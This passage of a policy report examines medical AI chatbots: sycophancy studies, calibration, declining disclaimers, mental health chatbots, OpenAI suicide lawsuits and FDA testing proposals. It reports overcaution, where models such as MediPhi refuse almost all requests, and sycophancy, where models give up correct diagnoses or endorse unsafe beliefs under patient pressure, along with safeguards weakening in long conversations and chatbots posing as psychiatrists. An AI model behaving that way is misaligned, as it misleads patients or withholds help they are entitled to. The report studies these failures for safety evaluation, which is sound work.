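Counting only these adoptions understates the problem, because models often switched to a third diagnosis. When the patient suggested the plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its first choice in 41.5% of conversations and Claude in 29.5%. When the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their first choice 65% of the time on average.

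GPT-5.6 Luna also changed many diagnoses after a neutral follow-up question, so some of its changes may reflect instability rather than sycophancy. Many of the cases were very hard, and giving up a wrong diagnosis does no harm, so the loss of accuracy on the easier, exam-style cases is more informative. On those cases, Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna each lost about 12 percentage points after three rounds of pressure towards a plausible wrong answer. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the paid versions may do better.

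The most persuasive simulated patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed. Manoranjan and colleagues compare this patient with Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia whose story appeared in the New York Times. An AI had wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. Two doctors contradicted the AI, but he refused treatment until it was too late.

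Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, measured unsafe advice instead of changed diagnoses. They wrote 600 conversations in which a user states an unsafe belief, for instance about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen, and then defends it in four more messages. Across 20 models, the share of answers that supported the unsafe belief was:

| What the user's message contained | Unsafe agreement |
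|---|---|
| 1. The question and the unsafe belief | 5.9% |
| 2. The user's own experience | 58.5% |
| 3. What friends and family say | 39.0% |
| 4. Articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5. A demand to agree | 75.7% |

The fall at the third message shows little improvement, since 46.3% of the answers there were too vague to count either way. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, agreeing in 21.9% of its answers, but about half of its conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the average rate from 58.0% to 43.9%.

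*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials on five open models. The models gave sycophantic answers 7.0% of the time when a user challenged a correct answer, and 2.5% of the time when the user's first message already contained the false claim. Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the user in 34.9% of its answers in MedPRESS but in under 1% of those that Ping and colleagues scored.

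The design of the tests probably explains most of this difference. Ping and colleagues challenged each answer once, mostly about facts, whereas Joy and Farhan applied pressure four times about what the user should do. Joy and Farhan also counted an answer as unsafe if it supported the belief, even if it contained sensible warnings. Ping and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B itself as the judge, which might have favoured its own answers, although its verdicts agreed well with human ones. They found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. A company could therefore get a low rate by choosing easy questions, so a regulator should not accept a "sycophancy rate" without seeing the test.

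The odds of the models giving in were also 2.6 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. Surprisingly, fabricated sources made the models less likely to abandon an answer they had already given. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the rate under challenge only slightly, from 7.8% to 6.3%.

Companies' results do not carry over well from one test to another. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) found that Google's Gemini models resisted pressure best, followed by OpenAI's and then Anthropic's. By October, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was the steadiest of the nine models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested, though these did not include Gemini.

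Reasoning before answering has mixed effects. It delayed the first unsafe answer for three of the four models that Joy and Farhan tested this way, but the fourth gave one sooner. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning improved accuracy but could also help a model justify a user's wrong suggestion.

In these experiments, the first objection mattered more than the length of the conversation. Most of the changed diagnoses came right after it, and in MedPRESS unsafe agreement rose about tenfold between the first and second messages. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), which pressured medical image models for up to ten rounds, notes that adaptive pressure on general topics keeps weakening models' resistance over many turns. Even ten rounds is short compared with the year of messages behind Scott Winters's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's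 memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

An ordinary accuracy test ends with the first answer, so it doesn't measure whether a model keeps a correct answer when a patient objects. A better test would have the patient object several times without new evidence, and report how many correct answers the model keeps. It should also include cases where the patient is right, so that a model cannot pass by rejecting every objection.

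### Confidence and calibration

A wrong answer does more harm if it sounds certain. Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

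ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, and 51 of them (85%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 70% confidence, and 28 of them (70%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions and asked how certain they were of each answer. Four of the results were:

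| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini was more accurate than Claude but worse calibrated, because it was overconfident. The average error also varied by subject (0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine), so a single overall figure can hide a weak area.

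*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when no listed answer is right, by replacing the correct option in 500 exam questions with "insufficient information". GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, but it chose the new option only 19% of the time, compared with 38% for the older GPT-4o. However, GPT-5 expressed less confidence, giving a wrong answer with high confidence in 19% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

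This test is harsher than it looks because the questions still contained enough information to work out the answer. "None of these" would have been a more accurate option than "insufficient information", so a model that detected that no listed answer was correct might still have picked the closest one.

High stated confidence also does little to stop a model from abandoning a diagnosis when challenged. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, the models rated their confidence in nearly every leading diagnosis at 4 or 5 out of 5. After a patient merely disagreed, MedGemma-27B, a medical model, gave up 27% of the diagnoses it had rated 5, and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 94%.

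An accuracy test can't detect false confidence because it records only whether each answer is right. The same questions could detect it if the tester also asked the assistant to rate its confidence in each answer and added some questions that have no good answer. But patients normally see prose without a confidence rating, so a test for consumer products would have to ask readers how sure the answers sound and compare that with how often the answers are right.

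### The decline of disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models' answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The researchers sent 500 common patient questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. For the questions, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. For images, the reported rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

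Disclaimers clearly became less common in answers to the text questions, though the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The final figure for images is doubtful, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

The decline also varied by subject. In 2022, 80.7% of answers about mental health had a disclaimer, but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions did. Even in 2022, the woman asking about sertraline and St John's wort would have been very unlikely to see one.

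Later studies found many more disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports them in 82.8% of text answers about back pain, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but in only 28% of answers about images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Differences in prompts and in what counts as a disclaimer probably explain much of the gap between these results and those of Sharma and colleagues, who did not count advice to see a doctor and tested models through developer access instead of the consumer apps.

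Sharma and colleagues think the decline in disclaimers leaves users less protected, because users may mistake a fluent answer for professional advice. The researchers want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case.

Another possible explanation is that disclaimers became mostly uninformative as the models improved, so companies removed them. Among the image models, those with higher diagnostic accuracy tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But accuracy rose and disclaimers fell over the same years, so this does not prove that one led to the other. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* provides better support. It found almost no relationship between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and how often its answers were potentially harmful. Manoranjan and colleagues also cite an experiment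 in which warnings about sycophancy changed what people thought of an AI but not how much it influenced them.

The second reading is more convincing for the standard sentence, whatever its legal weight. A notice that doesn't address the woman's case gives her no reason to act differently. A specific warning, such as telling her to call a pharmacist today because shaking and sweating can be signs of serotonin syndrome, is useful no matter how accurate the model is. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* comes closer to measuring whether warnings are useful in this way, because it grades referral advice as well as disclaimers and compares both with the urgency of the question.

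Accuracy tests normally give no credit for warnings, so they would not detect it if warnings disappeared. Counting warning phrases would detect this, but it can't show whether the warnings protect anyone. To test that, researchers can add a warning to some answers at random and ask people what they would do next. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) used this design with voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

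### Refusing too much

A developer can reduce most of these failures by making the model refuse more often, but then people with reasonable questions get no help. *Medical False Statements*, from heise online, describes a study in which a medical model called MediPhi accepted no false medical claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

The fine-tuning by Chen and colleagues had a milder form of this side effect. They gave the two retrained models 20 valid requests, half of them based on real FDA drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12, and both refused more often than before the training. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. That seems generous for Llama 3 8B, which refused eight valid requests, although 20 requests are too few for a reliable rate.

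Confidence thresholds involve the same trade-off. An assistant that declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 80% will withhold some correct answers along with the wrong ones, and Boie and colleagues point out that no single threshold suits every use. Refusals can also be arbitrary. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that refusals depended more on the chatbot and the date than on the patient's complaint, and that the researchers could often bypass them.

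A single-question accuracy test can detect over-refusal if it marks refusals as wrong, but exam questions rarely resemble the personal requests that a cautious model refuses. A safety test that counts only harmful answers would give MediPhi a perfect score. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by reserving its top mark for a model that explains the clinical reason for disagreeing without giving in or becoming unhelpfully rigid. Testers could also pair each unsafe request with a similar safe one and report both error rates. For example, an assistant that won't approve taking St John's wort with sertraline should still say that an ordinary dose of paracetamol is usually fine.

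## Chatbots used for mental health support

Mental health support is probably the hardest use of general-purpose assistants for device law to classify. Many forms of therapy are mostly conversation, so an assistant that discusses someone's feelings may be doing part of a therapist's job. Steptoe cites a Harvard Business Review ranking that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI in 2025.

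### Comfort, coping skills and treatment

In slides for an advisory committee meeting in November 2025, FDA (2025) gave an example of a mental health app in each regulatory category:

| Category | The FDA's example |
|---|---|
| Not a device | Daily motivational tips to reduce stress |
| Enforcement discretion | A "Skill of the Day" that helps patients diagnosed with anxiety keep up their coping skills |
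| Device the FDA oversees | Computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders |

A general-purpose assistant can do all three in one conversation. The woman who takes sertraline might write to ChatGPT after a bad day at work and ask for help winding down, which is stress relief. Then she says that her doctor has diagnosed anxiety, and asks for a breathing exercise. An hour later she writes that she is a failure and everyone knows it. The assistant asks what evidence she has and helps her describe her day more fairly, which is a standard technique in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts.

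A chatbot's move from explaining insulin to recommending a dose is fairly easy to spot, because the answer then includes a number of units. Therapy has no equivalent sign, since a therapist's question about the evidence for a belief is one that a sensible friend might also ask. Classification therefore depends even more than usual on what the maker claims. A company that offers its chatbot for companionship or stress relief can call it a wellness product, but one that offers it as a treatment for depression is making a device claim. OpenAI makes no such claim for ChatGPT.

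Wellness products must also be low-risk, and speakers at the November meeting disagreed about whether a chatbot for emotional support can meet that condition. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research non-profit, called the FDA's distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots are low-risk and that existing rules are enough. He said Slingshot repeatedly tells users that Ash cannot diagnose them. Zuckerman has the better argument for a chatbot that anyone can use, because a disclosure does little for someone whose condition worsens months later.

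### The November 2025 committee meeting

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The committee's advice therefore concerns products that their makers intend for mental health conditions, not general assistants such as ChatGPT, although several speakers brought those up.

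The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, that treats major depressive disorder in adults who are not in therapy (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025). The hypothetical patient was often tearful and had always refused therapy, but was willing to try software. The FDA then asked what would change if the maker gradually widened the product's use. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that members seemed shocked by some of the questions and at times lost for words.

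| Version of the product | The committee's response |
|---|---|
| Prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, but a clinician should assess the patient first and agree a plan in case symptoms get worse |
| Over the counter, for people with a diagnosis | Only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable check of the diagnosis |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician | Much riskier, because current AI cannot reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidality |
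| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | The highest risk, with a very high bar for evidence |
| For people aged 21 or younger | Large paediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight; strong discomfort with any over-the-counter use |

For the prescription version, committee members wanted trials that compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so almost any attention can look effective by comparison. Members also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible and to measure how well patients function in daily life, as well as their scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. They asked for the false-negative rate for safety events, meaning how often the chatbot misses a sign of danger. They suggested testing in steps, beginning under a clinician's oversight.

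Members discussed safeguards including a one-tap button for emergency help, reminders of what the device is for, warnings about overuse, and a clear statement that the therapist is not human. One member, Tom Maddox, doubted that reminders alone could overcome automation bias and thought regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. Members also wanted makers to monitor devices after sale for declining performance and excessive use, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

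### What has happened since

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices does not set new policy. As of December 2026, the agency does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. At the November meeting, the head of its device centre said that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices it had authorised was of this kind. The FDA has authorised other mental health software, including aids for diagnosing autism and assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

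One generative AI therapy product has reached American patients with the FDA's agreement. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the agency can choose not to enforce its authorisation requirement while a company supplies its device through a Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that the device must support clinician-supervised treatment, and that the FDA expects the company to collect data and eventually apply for authorisation. The agency admitted two mental health companies, SonderMind and Limbic, in August 2026, MedTech Dive reported.

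Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes Limbic's Unpacked, an AI voice that delivers CBT over the telephone. Limbic's software checks everything the patient says before a foundation model receives it, and checks each reply before the patient hears it. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can take over. Unpacked is not for people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders.

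Limbic's main published study randomly assigned 227 volunteers to a single session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's system of checks. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts on a standard scale of therapist skill without knowing who or what had conducted each session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5, while the ordinary models averaged 3.2, and it also scored higher than the human therapists. The study did not measure whether anyone recovered.

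The study's results were weaker for the part of the system that detects risk, which had an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,626 messages. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the detector would miss about three in ten risky messages. That is a good reason to have clinicians supervise Unpacked and to exclude suicidal patients, neither of which is practical for a general-purpose assistant.

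### Woebot and Therabot

Woebot was a chatbot that guided people through exercises based on cognitive behavioral therapy. It launched in 2017, and in 2021 its maker obtained an FDA breakthrough designation for a separate product for postpartum depression, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation offers closer contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell the product. The FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved the Woebot products for adults, adolescents and new mothers described in the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study*.

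The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (2025), a reporter for STAT, that the app closed because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorisation. She said this was a problem even before the company tried to work out how to add generative AI. This is her own account, and other business difficulties may have contributed.

Researchers at Dartmouth developed Therabot. They first trained models on online support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but those models gave unsafe or ineffective answers. They then had experts write example conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) and trained Therabot on those.

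In March 2025, *NEJM AI* published a randomised trial of the chatbot Therabot in 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the other 104 stayed on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in users at risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group.

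These results are promising, but the trial used the kind of comparison the FDA's committee later considered too weak. Staff also monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot. It was too small to reveal rare harms. If Therabot seriously harmed one user in a hundred, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 106 users would be affected. At the November meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That seems too dismissive of a randomised trial, though it is fair for unsupervised use.

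General-purpose assistants have reached far more people than either product, without undergoing a device review or having to run a trial. The rules therefore impose the highest costs on companies that openly offer treatment. If those companies give up, as Woebot did, many of their potential users will probably turn to ChatGPT. Weakening the requirements for therapy chatbots would reduce this imbalance but would not make ChatGPT safer.

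### How many ChatGPT users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the shares of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of serious distress. The last column of the table below applies those shares to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
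|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in its method could alter the estimates considerably, and that its detection system flags some conversations wrongly. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any service with 900 million users will include many people who are suicidal. But with this many users, even a low failure rate is not very reassuring, because if ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the people in the first row, that would be 13,500 people a week.

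OpenAI published these estimates alongside an update to GPT-5. In tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, the share of responses that met the company's own standards rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, and from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar problems. The company had chosen conversations in which models were likely to fail, so failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower. Clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which suggests that the standard is uncertain.

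The 27% figure is still remarkable because it is for a version of GPT-5 that was already in use. OpenAI did not say until October that it would add emotional reliance and emergencies such as psychosis to the standard safety tests for future models. A company seeking clearance for a therapy device would have had to analyse such hazards before release.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. According to the Ars Technica article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did. The count alone does not show how ChatGPT behaved, because it would include any messages urging him to call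 a suicide helpline.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. According to the company, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period. This makes the family's account more plausible but does not establish what happened in Adam's case.

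No court appears to have decided whether the allegations are true. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', proceed together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge now in charge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). The cases were still pending when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on 1 December, and they could last for years.

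The plaintiffs in the California product liability lawsuits against OpenAI argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). They can make that argument without showing that ChatGPT is a medical device. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

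### OpenAI's later safety changes

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can alert parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, which the company began releasing in May. A user names a friend or relative, who has to accept. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the situation, ideally within an hour, and decide whether to send a short message that includes none of the conversation. This could help a good deal, but only if the user sets it up before a crisis.

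A week later, OpenAI announced "safety summaries". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and can use them in later conversations. Suppose a man writes on Monday that he wants to die, and on Thursday asks an ordinary-looking question about his medication in a new chat. A summary of Monday's conversation gives ChatGPT a better chance of recognising that the second question may be dangerous.

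### State laws on AI therapy

The FDA regulates products, while American states license the people who provide therapy, and some states now restrict therapy provided by AI. Illinois banned it in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026, according to Steptoe. These laws regulate the service, so a company cannot avoid them by showing that its chatbot is a wellness product under FDA rules. Someone must still decide what counts as therapy, and the woman's late-night conversation is no easier to classify under these laws than under device law.

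In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, for practising medicine without a licence. The state alleges that the service's chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over various alleged violations, many of them similar to earlier claims against Meta.

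### Which evidence would have revealed the weakening safeguards?

If ChatGPT had been a device, the usual evidence might still have missed the weakening of its safeguards in long conversations:

| Type of evidence | Would it reveal safeguards that weaken in long conversations? |
|---|---|
| Benchmark of single questions | No, because each conversation ends after one answer |
| Human factors study | Unlikely, because participants usually complete set tasks in a short sitting |
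| Study of single therapy sessions, such as Limbic's | Unlikely, because the problem may take far longer to appear |
| Trial lasting several weeks, with staff reading the messages | Possibly, if enough participants have long conversations and some reach a crisis |
| Monitoring after sale | Yes, if the company analyses failures by length of conversation, but only after users have faced the risk |

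The false-negative rate that the committee requested comes closest to what a regulator would need. But an overall rate could hide failures in very long conversations, just as it could hide missed emergencies in triage. A model that responds safely to 99% of crisis messages in short conversations and 80% in very long ones would score about 98% overall if only 5% of the test conversations were very long. Neither of the FDA's accounts of the meeting mentions reporting results by conversation length. Members worried about "drift", but that usually means a change in performance over months, whereas these safeguards can weaken within one conversation even if the model stays the same.

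A direct test would be fairly simple. Testers could place the same sign of suicidal intent at the 5th, 50th and 500th message of otherwise similar conversations and compare the answers. They would also need to spread signs of danger across several chats, because people often start new ones.

OpenAI has developed tests of this general kind, but its published results are hard to interpret. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. A score above 95% cannot rise by half, so the second test must have been harder or measured something different. The company also did not give the scores before and after the improvement. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90%, or one from 40% to 60% that would still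 leave four in ten responses unsafe.

At the November meeting, two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology urged the FDA to require companies to let independent researchers, clinicians and patients test models in simulated crises. These testers could then run the same long conversations on each new model and publish the scores.

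## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on testing generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on how it might assess generative AI devices. The paper covers several problems that current evidence requirements largely miss, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations. The agency included 26 questions and took comments on them until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874.

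The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance or proposed policy. On the paper's web page, the agency adds that it is not announcing expectations about evidence, even proposed ones. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that responses to the paper would inform future guidance. According to Covington, many people had expected draft guidance in August, and formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's earlier policy on AI devices also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and the key guidance came years later.

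Software testers normally try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. The FDA wants new methods for generative AI because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

### Activity and consequence

The FDA suggests grading the risk of each device function on two axes. The activity axis describes what the function does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out its four positions:

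- information that does not direct action, such as a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event
- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

Actions include assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders.

The consequence axis describes how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is near the bottom. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, is near the top, even though the software only provides information in each case. An action can therefore carry less risk than advice. Among actions, the FDA considers software prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat less risky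 than software starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The difference between informing and directing is a matter of degree. Hall Render explains that an answer may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. ChatGPT is informing the woman who takes sertraline if it tells her that St John's wort also raises serotonin activity, but it is directing her if it says that someone on her dose could safely take one tablet a day.

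This is a better test than the one participants in the British regulator's workshop used, because adding "may" to a diagnosis would not change a function's position on the FDA's grid.

Risk can also be higher when users are less able to check the output. Patients often cannot check an answer, and a generalist may be less able to do so than a specialist. Users may also be unable to check a measurement, so software that only reports a number can still be high on the consequence axis. For chatbots, the FDA is considering judging risk across the realistic course of a conversation instead of one answer at a time. A general-purpose assistant would be rated as higher risk under that approach, because a conversation that starts with breakfast can realistically move on to insulin.

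The grid does not measure how often a device is wrong. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She matches activity to probability, because human oversight decreases as a function becomes more autonomous. But oversight is only one factor in the probability of harm. An assistant that gives bad advice in one conversation in 20 would have the same position on the grid as one that gives it in one in 20,000, and only testing would show the difference.

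The grid could also discourage useful answers. Telling a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance is more directive than listing the possible causes. If a more directive function needs more evidence, a company could save money by making its assistant vague. The FDA partly guards against this by treating a failure to escalate as a harm. It also treats unnecessary escalation as a harm, because it can cause anxiety, waste resources and make people trust the tool less.

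### Assessing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evidence before sale, modelled on how doctors qualify. Doctors pass exams, practise under supervision and undergo further assessment during their careers, rather than being tested on every case they might meet. A generative AI device would similarly go through benchmarking, clinical confirmation and then monitoring after sale.

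According to Innolitics, the FDA cites a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, and work by Freyer and colleagues. Wachter is the physician who tested ChatGPT Health on his own records, and Freyer is among the researchers who want European regulators to enforce device law more firmly. Utah is trying a related idea in state pilots, including one in which an AI prescribes acne treatments and physicians check fewer of its decisions as it handles more cases, Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026.

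The comparison with doctors has limits. A doctor who can explain diabetic ketoacidosis in an exam will usually recognise it in a patient, but a model's answer can name a danger sign and then explain it away, as ChatGPT Health's did in the asthma cases. A recurring error in a model can also affect millions of people on the same day, far more than one doctor treats. But testers can test a model on thousands of cases in an afternoon and repeat them after every update, which they could never do with a doctor.

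The FDA would test the finished product as users receive it, not the foundation model alone. A high exam score for the foundation model would therefore not be enough to qualify a product built on it.

### The ten benchmarking elements

Benchmarking here means running many standard tests without involving patients who are receiving care. The FDA proposes ten elements. The maker would use those relevant to its device's intended use and risk. The right-hand column gives an invented test for each element, based on the example of the woman who takes sertraline.

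| Element | What the FDA would examine | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation as a case develops, over-reassurance, escalating too little or too much | She first mentions shaking and sweating in her fourth message |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Manipulation, prompts designed to break the rules, gradual drift, refusing too much | She begs the assistant to approve the combination |
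| S.3 Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | She asks about a herb that few people have studied |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, contraindications, interactions, special groups of patients | She asks whether the two products interact |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions, missed causes, settling on an answer too early | She writes only that she feels odd |
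| E.3 Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | She types 500 mg instead of 50 mg |
| E.4 Communication | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias | She does not know what serotonin is |
| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, rephrasing, the order of information, long conversations | She asks the same question in 50 different ways |
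| R.2 Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy levels | She writes in dialect, with spelling mistakes |
| A.1 Acting as an agent | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, human approval before irreversible steps | The assistant offers to cancel her prescription |

An ordinary medical exam covers E.1 and perhaps some of E.2 and E.3. Most of the other elements concern how the device behaves, so the FDA has recognised that a knowledgeable model can still be unsafe. Under this approach, the agency could ask for the conversational tests that are missing from UpDoc's public record.

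### Setting and marking the tests

The device maker would have to define the tests, marking criteria and pass mark beforehand. The people who judge the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the foundation model. The FDA would accept a language model as the judge if it met the same expectation of independence.

OpenAI's HealthBench results would not currently meet that expectation, because one of the company's own models grades the answers. OpenAI could fix this fairly easily by using an outside judge. Any AI judge can misclassify sensible advice, though, as happened in the follow-up to the Mount Sinai test. Innolitics, which sells testing services, recommends checking an AI judge against a sample graded by humans.

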